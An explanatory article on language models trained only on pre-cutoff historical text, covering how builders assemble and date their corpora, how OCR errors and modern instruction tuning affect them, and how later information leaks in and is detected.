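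The Polish National Library holds the best press of the period, but its server blocked access to the text when Kocur was collecting, so the corpus's only periodicals are those that other libraries digitised. The corpus can't add much more from the Internet Archive, because Kocur has already collected about 295,000 of the roughly 358,000 Polish items it lists from those years.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, selected 12,262 classical Chinese books with 1.28 billion characters from two open collections, Daizhige and Kanripo. Volunteers and scholars transcribed much of this kind of material long ago, so scanning errors are less of a problem, but the genres differ from those of an English library. Buddhist and Daoist canons account for about 12% of the characters in the candidate books. Liu halved their weight in training and repeated the most ancient texts up to 2.5 times. Court chronicles dominate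 the material from the last dynasty, but they stop in 1820 because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. As a result, the model's coverage thins out about twenty years before its 1840 cutoff.

*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports an argument from their workshop in Zurich. A participant named Ahmad said that a historical model is never a neutral reconstruction of its period, because it reflects which papers survived, which ones libraries digitised and which languages dominate. This selection also matters for tests of generalization, mostly when a model fails. For example, an English-only corpus leaves out the German journals that published much of the physics of 1900. If a model trained on it cannot get from the physics of that time to a later theory, the cause may be missing material rather than a lack of ability.

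### Deciding what is old enough

A corpus's cutoff can apply to the date of printing or the date of composition. Luo and colleagues filter on the year in the library catalogue, which for most books is the year of printing, so an 1880 edition of Plato counts as a nineteenth-century document. Liu includes any text composed before 1840, regardless of when it was first printed. Using the date of composition suits a literature that people copied and reprinted for two thousand years, but someone has to establish when each work was written, and the Chinese collections have no publication dates.

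Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. Liu then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters of each of 9,643 books. Claude sorted the books into works from before 1840, later works, modern critical editions and works it could not date. Liu dropped the last three groups, a total of 1,234 books. A modern model therefore helped choose the training text, but none of its own writing entered the corpus.

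The University of Zurich team behind the Ranke-4B family of models also drops documents when the date given by the source is uncertain, as DGoettlich explains in a forum exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). If a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest. This excludes some text that was probably old enough, but the loss seems justified because even a small chance of a leak weakens a result so much.

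Luo and colleagues then clean the text by rejoining words that the software split at the end of a line, discarding fragments made up largely of capitals or symbols, and removing library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Kocur reports that similar cleaning removed 16.1% of the bytes in the Internet Archive documents, mainly through a rule that drops a line of four or more words when fewer than 55% of them are alphabetic.

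That rule removes a lot of garbage, but the lines it dropped also held 52% of all the digits in the text. The corpus therefore has much less material from price lists and tables than the originals did. Questions about grain prices, for example, would test the model on the kind of material that the cleaning removed.

The builders also look for duplicates, since several libraries may have scanned the same work. Extra copies waste training, and a copy in the text reserved for testing contaminates the test. Kocur removed 418 of 298,102 documents, counting only nearly identical ones as duplicates. Liu removed 1,388 books using a looser rule, which drops a book if at least 70% of its sampled clauses appear in a larger one.

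The tokenizer can also carry modern information. Ready-made tokenizers have vocabularies chosen for modern text, so Luo and colleagues trained their own on the old corpus, with 32,000 tokens. Liu avoided word pieces and gave nearly every Chinese character in the corpus its own token, 27,850 in all.

### The models so far

The table lists the main models that can generate text. Three come from Michael Hla, Trip Venturella, and the pair Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian, whose projects Luo and colleagues compare with their own. B stands for billion and M for million.

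| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13B | 260B tokens, English | Levine and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24B | 54B tokens, English | Luo and colleagues |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4B | 80B tokens | Göttlich and colleagues |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29B | English from before 1900 | Hla |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | Up to 1.2B | London texts, 1800–1875 | Grigorian and Yaghoobian |
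| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983M | 1.24B tokens, classical Chinese | Liu |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47M, 107M and 349M | 6.75B tokens, Polish | Kocur |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340M | British texts, 1837–1899 | Venturella |

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie-1930, with the same architecture and amount of training compute but with text from the present-day web. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of old text from the effect of a small model. Hla gave GPT-1900 further training in physics in an attempt to get it to rediscover later theories.

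The small models took little money or computing time to train. Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104, and Liu's took 21 hours on a single H100 graphics processor. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project that built a model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80. Preparing the data took most of the effort.

Such models can be useful for questions about language. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues found that efficient training on modest historical corpora produces useful models of how words change meaning. But we shouldn't expect a model of this size to forecast a war or work out a theory, and its failure would be almost no evidence about whether a larger one could.

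Progress with larger models seems to have been slower than their makers hoped. Levine and colleagues planned a summer 2026 release for a model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In mid-September their announcement still described this as a plan, and the model does not appear to have come out since. Göttlich and colleagues promised to add the full training procedure and further results for Ranke-4B to their public code repository. No newer version of Ranke-4B seems to have followed, and Kocur, writing in late 2026, still describes the model as it was in 2025.

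### The limits of old text

The supply of old text is finite, which restricts how large a useful model can be. Kocur applies a well-known rule from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. The best balance comes at roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. By this rule, talkie-1930 has just enough text (260 / 13 = 20), and so does Ranke-4B (80 / 4 = 20). TypewriterLM has far less:

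$$\frac{54 \text{ billion tokens}}{7.24 \text{ billion parameters}} \approx 7.5$$

Builders can make up the shortfall by training on the same text several times. TypewriterLM's training made 2.59 passes through its corpus, for a total of about 140 billion tokens, which raised the ratio to 19 tokens per parameter. Lüshi-1840's training made about 4.8 passes, which raised its ratio from 1.3 to only 6.

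A model usually learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, because it has already learned part of what the passage can teach. Kocur found that adding parameters to the Polish models improved results about twice as much as a second pass through the text. The largest of these models had about 19 different tokens per parameter. The second pass did help, so repetition is reasonable when no more documents are available, but it can't replace new ones.

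Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, partly by adding other languages, and that this would be enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. A trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model would still be about four years behind today's commercial models, and its corpus would be less than a fiftieth of the 50 trillion words that Evans thinks a leading model needs. The supply of text from before 1931 grows only when someone digitises more of it, whereas commercial developers can also collect new text as people write it.

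### What scanning errors cost

Better transcription would make the pages that libraries have already scanned more useful for training. Conventional OCR works well on clean pages with simple layouts but badly on most others. In a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, it turned "everything" into "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues tested how such errors affect training by comparing models trained on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of compute, the model trained on conventional OCR reached 30% of the performance of the one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%.

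Since the texts were the same, the difference must come from the transcription and not from old subjects or old language. The exact percentages are less informative, because Levine and colleagues do not explain how they combined 63 test scores into a single measure. Still, a gap this large means that scanning errors cause part of a vintage model's weakness. Levine and colleagues suspect that these errors, together with the different subjects covered in old books, explain why talkie-1930 does worse than its modern twin on some tests.

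Average error rates can hide how bad scanning errors are. Kocur corrected a sample of the Polish text by hand and found errors in only 0.68% of characters where the text was legible, but 45% of the sampled passages were beyond correction. Scanning errors can also change dates, which makes it harder to find documents from after the cutoff. In one Polish encyclopedia, the software read the year 1289 as 1989.

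Scanning everything again with newer software that combines image recognition with a language model would give more accurate transcriptions, but Levine and colleagues found that such systems tend to insert modern facts that are not on the page. These insertions are worse than garbled text because they violate the first of the four conditions and can't be found by looking for spelling mistakes. Levine and colleagues are therefore developing their own OCR system for historical documents and plan to transcribe the whole talkie corpus again.

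Human transcription also brings in some modern influence, though a milder kind. The literary texts in Wolne Lektury have modernised spelling, which Kocur accepted in return for text without scanning errors. Twentieth-century editors added the punctuation and paragraphs in Liu's Chinese texts. Liu also had to convert one collection from simplified to traditional characters, and the conversion replaced the character for "says" with the one for "cloud" about 14,000 times. The cutoff therefore applies to the wording of the books but not to their spelling or punctuation. This hardly matters for a test of forecasting, but it would matter to someone studying how people wrote.

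### How talkie learned to converse

Instruction training requires sample requests and replies, and the easiest way to get thousands is to have a modern model write them. Hla used a modern model to write the replies for GPT-1900, according to Luo and colleagues, so the second of the four conditions is not guaranteed.

Levine and colleagues trained talkie-1930 to converse in three rounds. The first used only old books, chosen for their regular structure: etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. A dictionary, for instance, pairs each word with a definition, so it is easy to convert into questions and answers. The books included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859 and a 1914 collection of practical recipes and formulas.

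These books contain few examples of someone summarising a document or keeping up a long conversation. In the second round, Levine and colleagues therefore generated prompts for such tasks, had talkie answer them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers. They then used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's parameters to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. On prompts reserved for testing, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Because Claude judged the answers in both training and testing, part of that gain may reflect its particular preferences.

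For the third round, they had Claude Opus 4.6 converse with talkie, kept the better conversations and trained talkie on them to fix the remaining minor flaws in how it conversed.

The second round poses a limited risk of teaching talkie modern facts, because talkie learns from its own answers and Claude only ranks them. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, far too little to explain who won a war. But thousands of choices can push the model in a consistent direction. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie came out of this training "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on websites.

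A judge trained on modern text could also affect the content of talkie's answers. Suppose talkie gives two explanations of beriberi, one blaming a fungus and the other something missing from the diet. Claude's training data covers vitamins, so it may rate the second higher even if its task is only to rate how well the answer follows the instruction. Levine and colleagues report no case of this, but over many questions such a preference would train talkie to favour ideas that later proved right. That would be a serious problem for a test of whether a model can find such ideas by itself.

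The training examples in the third round include Claude's own sentences, at least as the messages that talkie answers. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and they hope eventually to use vintage models as judges instead. This would require a vintage model good enough to tell a helpful answer from a poor one.

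### TypewriterLM's restricted vocabulary

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of the answers altogether. They start with a passage from before 1913, generate possible answers from it and let a program check every word. If *p* is the passage, *V(p)* the set of words in it, and *A* a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou", then an answer *y* passes only if

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

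Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program discards an answer that doesn't match the passage, with some allowance for different forms of a word and for scanning errors, such as two words run together. An answer based on a passage about drains could not include "infrastructure" or "bacteria" unless those words appeared in the passage.

This gives suitable answers but no questions, so Claude Opus wrote questions for the best 1,000, and people then checked them for later knowledge. A slightly larger version adds 30 dialogues. Half come from old catechisms and from literary exchanges by authors such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864, with the assistant's replies taken word for word from the speeches.

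Luo and colleagues had only a thousand examples, so they used them to train their own base model, which has a 1913 cutoff, to write a question that fits a given answer. They ran it on a large collection of answers that had passed the vocabulary check and so consisted of old words, then used a language model to filter out incoherent pairs. This left 287,860 question-answer pairs.

Some modern influence remains, because the question-writing model learned from Claude's 1,000 examples and language models helped to select the pairs in both sets. The vocabulary check also covers only words, so it can't prove that no later idea got through. A geology book of 1900 could easily contain "continents", "slowly" and "move", which are enough to state a theory that most geologists accepted only in the 1960s. This risk is probably small, because a single passage would not often contain all the words needed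 to state a later idea, and the answers are meant to follow their sources.

### What the stricter method costs

Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two models' answers to 376 requests that do not depend on modern knowledge. It chose TypewriterLM over GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases when TypewriterLM had trained on the small set, and in 42.0% when it had trained on the large one. They consider this competitive, given that GPT-1900 learned from unrestricted modern answers. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters, so one might have expected it to win. GPT-4o-mini may also be biased toward answers that sound modern, which would make the comparison unfair to TypewriterLM's stricter method.

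A second test used 263 requests with requirements that a program can check. TypewriterLM with the large set did not differ significantly from talkie-1930 on three of the four measures. With the small set, it did significantly worse on all four. More examples seem to help a model follow precise requirements, even though the small set had done slightly better with the GPT-4o-mini judge.

The difference is much greater when the models must recall facts. Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events from before their cutoffs and counted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct detail. The talkie base model succeeded on 2.9% of the events, and the instruction-trained version on 34.5%. TypewriterLM rose from 0.9% to 6.2% with the large set and to 3.6% with the small one.

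Talkie could hardly have learned so many dates from Claude's rankings, so most of its improvement presumably came from learning to use what it had already absorbed. Talkie is also nearly twice as large as the other model and had almost five times as much distinct text, so the comparison does not show that its method is five times better. The comparison suggests that a model with weak instruction training may fail a test even though the relevant facts are in its parameters.

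For some tests, researchers can avoid this trade-off by using the base model, which has no modern influence from instruction training. They can put several worked examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. Levine and colleagues used this method to test whether talkie could learn to write computer programs. It works when the answer is short and has a fixed form, such as a line of code or a probability. It is less practical for a long discussion in which the model has to explain its reasoning and respond to objections. For those discussions, testers have to accept either some modern influence or a less capable model.

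## How later information leaks in and how it is detected

Builders often discover that their filters failed only when they question the finished model. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie-1930 who was US president in 1936 and which important laws he signed, the answer included Franklin Roosevelt and three laws of the New Deal, his economic recovery programme. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed reader of the time might have guessed his name, but not the names of the laws. The answer misdated two of the laws and gave his time in office as 1933 to 1937, dates that would fit a source written during his first term.

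Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering of the training text. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, information about the Second World War and the United Nations also got past the classifier they built to catch later text.

### Wrong dates and long-running serials

Most builders filter by catalogue date, so a wrong date can let a modern book through. Kocur checked 3,978 Internet Archive documents that came from outside the Polish digital libraries. Other records showed that 13 of them were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. None of the 13 could be detected from the date field.

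The catalogue date for a journal or yearbook may also be the year of its first issue, which lets every later volume through the filter. Luo and colleagues found this problem when TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic on November 27, 1918. The correct date is October 28, but no text from 1913 or earlier could have supplied the year or the country. They traced the answer to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882.

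An earlier version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source is the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage Luo and colleagues found also mentions a 1965 law, so it dates from at least 52 years after the corpus's cutoff. They have not yet traced a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

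### Forewords, notes and translations

Later text can enter the training data through reissued books. A publisher who reissues a 1925 book in 1960 may add a preface, and the catalogue may still list the book under 1925. GPT-1900's data included a later foreword to a work by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Hla (posting as mhla) acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard GPT-1900 base model learned from some text written after 1900. He therefore also trained a base model on more strictly selected data for the physics experiments.

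Modern forewords are a particular problem for tests of scientific discovery. Publishers reissue the old works that later readers value, and a modern editor who introduces Boltzmann will probably explain what later physicists made of his ideas. Such leaks are therefore most likely in the books closest to the discoveries a tester wants the model to make.

Translations cause a similar problem. Wolne Lektury, the online library that supplied Kocur's literary texts, classifies each work by the period of the original, so a modern translation of an old novel counts as old. Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly too late: 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish version from the late 1930s. They make up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every text from this library whose author or translator lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, but some of them wrote or translated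 their texts before then.

### Transcription that adds words

Character error rate (CER), the usual measure of transcription quality, can miss the modern facts that newer text-recognition systems insert when transcribing old pages. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 ways of transcribing 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The best system, which combines image recognition with a language model, got a median of 1.72% of characters wrong per page, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract, a widely used conventional program.

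However, the newer systems made errors that the older ones rarely make. They added names to legible lists and replaced people and countries with others. Replacing one country with another changes only a few characters, so it barely affects the error rate. Most of the newer systems also wrote plausible words where the text was unreadable, although they had been instructed to mark it as illegible. Different systems wrote different words, which therefore probably came from their language training and not from the page.

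The text that these OCR systems invent is not always modern. Vesalainen (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, notes that they tend to modernise old spelling, but *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports the opposite for eighteenth-century Russian print, where models often inserted letters that were already obsolete. An auditor who looks only for modern-looking text would miss these errors. Comparing the output of two systems may work better. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining conventional and newer software because the two seem to make errors in different places.

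### Modern judges and selective preservation

Instruction training can add later information even if the corpus is clean. For example, an early version of talkie learned from Claude's rankings to answer in numbered lists. A habit like this is easy to notice, unlike a slight preference for explanations that later proved right.

Selective preservation, as in Evans's example of Mendel's work on peas, is even harder to detect, because every document involved is old. The Jagiellonian Digital Library supplied 78.6% of the text in the Polish corpus, so what the model learns about the nineteenth century depends heavily on what one institution collected and chose to digitise. Removing documents cannot correct this; a builder would have to add what the library left out, if it survives elsewhere.

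### Searching the corpus for later words

The simplest way to detect a leak is to search the corpus for words that should not appear in it. Before training the Polish models, Kocur searched for terms such as "Hitler", "Gestapo" and "ISBN", and found "Hitler" in 331 documents that had passed the date filter. He had to choose the terms carefully, because many words that sound modern are not. The Polish words for "tank" and "airport" were in print by 1918, and "Stalin" appeared in the press of 1914 as an ordinary surname. Future dates don't prove a leak either, since a newspaper of 1908 could report a loan due in 1968.

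Kocur therefore removed a document outright only if it contained an unambiguous term. Weaker evidence, such as a web address or several late dates, counted only if the spelling also looked late. After filtering, "Hitler" appeared nowhere in the corpus. Yet a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920 had passed every rule, and Kocur found it only by reading samples of the remaining documents. A modern historian writing about the Middle Ages might not use any of the listed words, so a keyword filter could miss the whole book.

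Cleaning the text before searching it can also remove evidence of leakage. Kocur's line filter, designed to remove garbled text and tables, had already dropped 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Some were probably misread older dates, but others may have been signs that a document was written after the cutoff.

Another method is to search for n-grams, exact sequences of *n* words or characters. This works well if the auditor has a copy of the text that should be absent. Kocur compared five-word sequences in the training text with those in 2,944 documents reserved for testing. In 51 of the reserved documents, at least 90% of the sequences also appeared in the training text, usually because two libraries had scanned the same book or a newspaper issue had two catalogue numbers. Kocur moved all reserved documents with an overlap of at least half into the training set. But two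 editions with different spelling share few exact sequences, and a reworded account of a later event may share none.

### The audit of Lüshi-1840

The classical Chinese model Lüshi-1840 is the best-documented example of a failed cutoff and its repair. For the first corpus, Liu dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which caused errors in both directions. Only about 1.5% of the corpus came from the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), so its coverage effectively stopped two centuries before the intended cutoff of 1840. But the corpus also contained the name of the Guangxu reign (1875–1908) 2,633 times and the modern term for "publishing house" 268 times. Of 11,980 files, 327 contained at least one of eight late markers, and Liu judged 22 of these to be late in their entirety because they contained so many.

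A simple test revealed the problem in the model trained on this corpus. Liu gave it the names of the Qing reigns in order, ending with the one current in 1840. Its most probable next character was the first character of Xianfeng, a reign that began in 1851. The model also explained "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, by giving the modern word.

Liu then rebuilt the corpus from 14,934 candidate books. Claude dated 9,643 of them, though in 6 of the 33 batches it assigned labels by category rather than title by title. Liu exempted the other 5,291 from this step because they belonged to established Buddhist and Daoist collections. He calls this exemption the weakest part of the process, since one of the collections is a Japanese edition of 1924–1934 that includes its editors' notes.

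Liu applied a second set of rules to the books that Claude had accepted. He dropped any book that had five or more late reign names or cited modern scholars at least three times. In the remaining books, he deleted paragraphs that contained late reign names, modern publishers, Western-style years or phrases that modern editors use. This removed 2.1 million characters from 797 books, or 0.16% of the text. He also inspected 150 of the books that Claude had labelled old, most of them from the riskiest groups, and found one probable error and one doubtful case. He added the rule for dropping whole books in response, so the sample does not provide an independent estimate of the errors left in the final corpus.

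When Liu searched the new corpus for the markers from the first audit, most had disappeared completely. As he points out, this only confirms that the rules ran, because the rules delete those same markers. He therefore searched again for markers that the rules did not use, and found:

- Fourteen dates from 1841 to 1850, in 11 books. The rules began with the reign of 1851, so they missed the last ten years of the previous one.
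- Endnotes from 1914 and 1921 in two books, dated in the traditional sixty-year cycle or written with variant characters.
- A medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924, and 38 books with modern footnote symbols.
- Fifteen notes by Japanese copyists and editors, dated 1841 to 1928.
- At least four whole books that were apparently too late, one of which mentions the Taiping war of 1850–1864.

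The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus, though for some the evidence concerns the printing or the compiler, not when the text was written. Liu has no total for the other material. He trained the model on all of it and published a list of the affected files, which is more than most builders have done. Other corpora may well contain as much later text, since few builders have searched for it with markers that their filters did not already use.

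### HISTORY-EVENT and recall of later events

Anyone with access to a model can check for leakage by asking it about events after its cutoff, even if they can't search its training corpus. In the forum exchange with vintermann, DGoettlich says the Zurich team does this during training to check that Ranke-4B learns facts from before its cutoff and not from after it.

Luo and colleagues built a larger test of this kind, called HISTORY-EVENT, from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines for 1700–2025. They gave the model a short description of each event and asked what the event was and what year it happened. They removed descriptions that contained a year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could not date and explain, which left 1,744 questions. Gemini then graded the answers by two criteria. The strict one requires the right year and a correct detail that isn't in the description,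 while the looser one requires only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, looser | Later events, strict | Later events, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie-1930, chat | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, large instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
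| TypewriterLM, small instruction set | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Low recall of later events is weak evidence against leakage when a model also recalls few earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it recalled only 0.5% of the events from before its cutoff. It would probably fail most of the questions about later events even if its corpus contained a complete history of the twentieth century. The strict scores of zero for talkie are also inconclusive, because it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in a previous run.

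The chat version of talkie recalled enough earlier events to support a rough estimate of how much leaked. On the looser criterion it recalled 53.3% of earlier events and 0.9% of later ones. If it recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, the share of later events that leaked would be

$$\frac{0.9\%}{53.3\%} \approx 1.7\%$$

The 0.9% corresponds to about nine of 1,025 events, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 0.8% to 3% around the 1.7% estimate. The assumption that a model recalls leaked events as reliably as earlier ones adds more uncertainty. The Battle of Waterloo appears in thousands of places in old books and newspapers, but a leaked event may appear in the training data only once, in a misdated yearbook, and models usually recall facts that appear once much less reliably. In that case, far more than 1.7% of later events may have leaked.

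On the other hand, some of the nine may not be leaks at all. The question describes the event, so a model could add a plausible detail that happens to be true. Some events from just after the cutoff were already planned before it, and a model could legitimately know about them. Gemini may also have marked a few answers too generously. To allow for this, let *r* be the chance that the model recalls a leaked event and *g* the chance that it passes on an event that did not leak. The share that leaked is then

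$$f = \frac{0.9\% - g}{r - g}$$

The values of *r* below 53.3% and the value of 0.5% for *g* in this table are made up.

| Chance of recalling a leaked event | Share leaked if nothing passes without a leak | Share leaked if 0.5% pass without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 53.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 5% | 18% | 9% |

The results for the base models also cast doubt on the assumption. The same calculation gives 3.4% for the talkie base model, which learned from the same old text as the chat version, and between 1.5% and 6.6% for the three versions of TypewriterLM. These differences come from only a few correct answers per model, but they show that the method can't measure a leak precisely. The estimate also averages over later events up to 2025, so if most of the leaked text dates from the 1930s and 1940s, as talkie's known leaks suggest, the share for those decades would be higher.

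Recall tests can miss later text even when there is a lot of it. Liu tried one based on courtesy names, the second names that educated Chinese men took as adults. A model had to pick each person's courtesy name from four options. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82.4% of people who died before 1800 and 34.8% of those born in 1840 or later, while a modern model fell only from 73.4% to 66.3%. Lüshi-1840's larger drop does not establish that its cutoff holds. When Liu added 34.3 million characters, mostly about later events, to the training text of a smaller model, its score on the later people was still 34%. The added court records and books seldom mention courtesy names, so the test did not detect them.

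A model will usually produce an answer even when its training data doesn't cover the event. Given the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, Kocur's largest Polish model dated it to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. That answer is plainly invented, but an invented answer to a less specific question could easily include a detail that a judge would accept.

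### Surprise relative to a modern model

Researchers can also check for leaks without having the model answer questions, by measuring how well it predicts a text. Luo and colleagues gave several models the HISTORY-EVENT descriptions with their years and calculated bits per byte for each, where a higher score means the text was harder to predict. For TypewriterLM's base model, the average rose from 1.235 for events before the cutoff to 1.604 for events after it, a ratio of 1.30. The scores began to rise shortly before the cutoff. Scores for a modern model, Llama 3.1, were roughly flat across the whole period, which suggests that descriptions of more recent events are not inherently harder to predict.

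However, a higher ratio does not mean that a model has seen less later text. The standard GPT-1900 base, whose training data Hla says includes some later text, has a ratio of 1.40, while TimeCapsuleLLM, which recalled no later events, has a ratio of only 1.19. A description of an event in 1987 may contain words such as "computer", and the year would be rare in a corpus of old text. The model could therefore assign the description a low probability even if its training data included something about the event.

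Liu designed a test that reduces the effect of changing vocabulary. He used the annals in a draft history of the Qing dynasty, which scholars compiled in 1914–1927 and which describes the years 1645 to 1911 in much the same official style throughout. He measured how many bits per character each passage cost Lüshi-1840 and divided this by the cost to Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. If *h* is the average cost, the result is

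$$\frac{h_{\text{Lüshi}}(\text{after 1840}) \, / \, h_{\text{Qwen}}(\text{after 1840})}{h_{\text{Lüshi}}(\text{up to 1820}) \, / \, h_{\text{Qwen}}(\text{up to 1820})} = \frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38$$

Lüshi-1840 was therefore slightly better than Qwen at predicting the passages about the earlier years and roughly a third worse at predicting those about the later years. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.33 to 1.44. The ratio stayed between 1.38 and 1.39 when Liu replaced Qwen with any of four other modern models. For modern models, the ratio was about 1.00.

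The rise does not prove that the cutoff is at 1840. The model's loss relative to Qwen's rises gradually, from a low of 0.88 in the 1770s to 1.04 in the 1820s and 1.31 in the 1850s. The court chronicles in the corpus also stop in 1820, twenty years before the intended cutoff. Other models trained on old Chinese text also show a rise, including one whose training collection contains the test history. That model had a lower loss on the text than any other model, but its ratio was still 1.09. A ratio above 1 therefore does not rule out direct contamination.

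To find out what causes the rise, Liu trained three smaller models with the same design but different training text. The first model's text excluded every book labelled Qing, so it ended at about 1644. The second model used the Lüshi-1840 corpus. The third used that corpus plus the 34.3 million characters of later text, which made it 2.7% larger.

| Training text | Ratio of relative surprise, after 1840 to before 1820 |
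|---|---|
| To 1644 | 1.09 |
| To 1840 | 1.33 |
| To 1840, plus later records | 1.16 |

Adding the later records roughly halved the excess over 1. Liu also compared the second and third models directly, without a modern reference. Their scores stayed within about 2% of each other in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model trained without them predicted the text 7% to 20% worse. A packing error that left the records for 1821–1861 out of one build provided a further check. The model trained on that build did 5% to 10% worse than the final version on the 1820s to 1850s but about the same on every other decade.

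This is good evidence that surprise depends on whether a model's training data includes sources for a given period. It also explains why the model whose training text stopped at about 1644 had a low ratio. That model was trained on almost none of the relevant records for any part of the Qing dynasty, so 1840 was not a boundary for it. The test measures how much of the source material for each period a model was trained on, which is related to its cutoff but not identical to it.

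The test also misses small leaks. Lüshi-1840 was trained on all the later notes and books that the audit found, yet its scores show no sign of them. Of Liu's tests on the models, only the prompt listing reign names exposed the late Qing text in the first corpus. After the repair, the first character of the next reign's name fell from first to 203rd among the model's predictions. But that prompt would not reveal the remaining material either.

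Some researchers try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular document by measuring how well it predicts the text. A common version of this method averages the log-probabilities of the fifth of the tokens that the model found least likely. Arunkumar and colleagues tested it on statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. They could check the results for OLMo-2 because its training text is searchable. An exact search showed that its Federal Reserve text ends on November 2, 2022, a year before the cutoff its developers state. Among documents of the same type from the same year, the scores did not separate those in the training text from those missing from it. Across years, the scores mostly reflected the period and type of document. A vintage model would therefore very likely give a modern document a poor score because of its style, whether or not a copy had leaked into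 the corpus.

### Leaked values and attitudes

All these tests look for facts or familiar text, but later attitudes can leak in without any later fact. An editor's note from 1960 might call an explorer's remarks about Africans regrettable without mentioning any event after 1900. A modern judge might also prefer the more tolerant of two answers during instruction training. In either case, the model could pass every question in HISTORY-EVENT and still give a misleading picture of what people thought in 1913. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have absorbed later social values, which they say are difficult to detect because someone has to draw out specific responses and judge them.

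Kocur's attempt to measure prejudice in the Polish models shows how hard that judgement is. The largest model continued 2,577 neutral passages, and Kocur used a word list to find 320 continuations that mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the true rate. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to 301 continuations from an earlier version of the list, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest.

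Even a reliable rate would need something to compare it with. For spelling, Kocur compared the model's output with real text from the period that Kocur had kept out of training. The model used a newer word ending 27% of the time in neutral passages, compared with 33% in the real text, a difference well within the margin of error. Researchers could do the same with attitudes by having one group of readers judge real and generated passages on the same subjects without knowing which is which. If the model's answers were consistently more modern than the real passages, that would be evidence of a leak, although instruction training could also have made the model more polite without changing much else.

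### When a small leak matters

A small leak only slightly changes an average score over many unrelated questions. Suppose a model has no skill and assigns every event a probability of 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25. If 1.7% of the answers leaked and the model gets those exactly right, its score improves only to 0.246. If 18% leaked, the highest estimate in the table above, its score improves to 0.205, and the model would appear to have skill.

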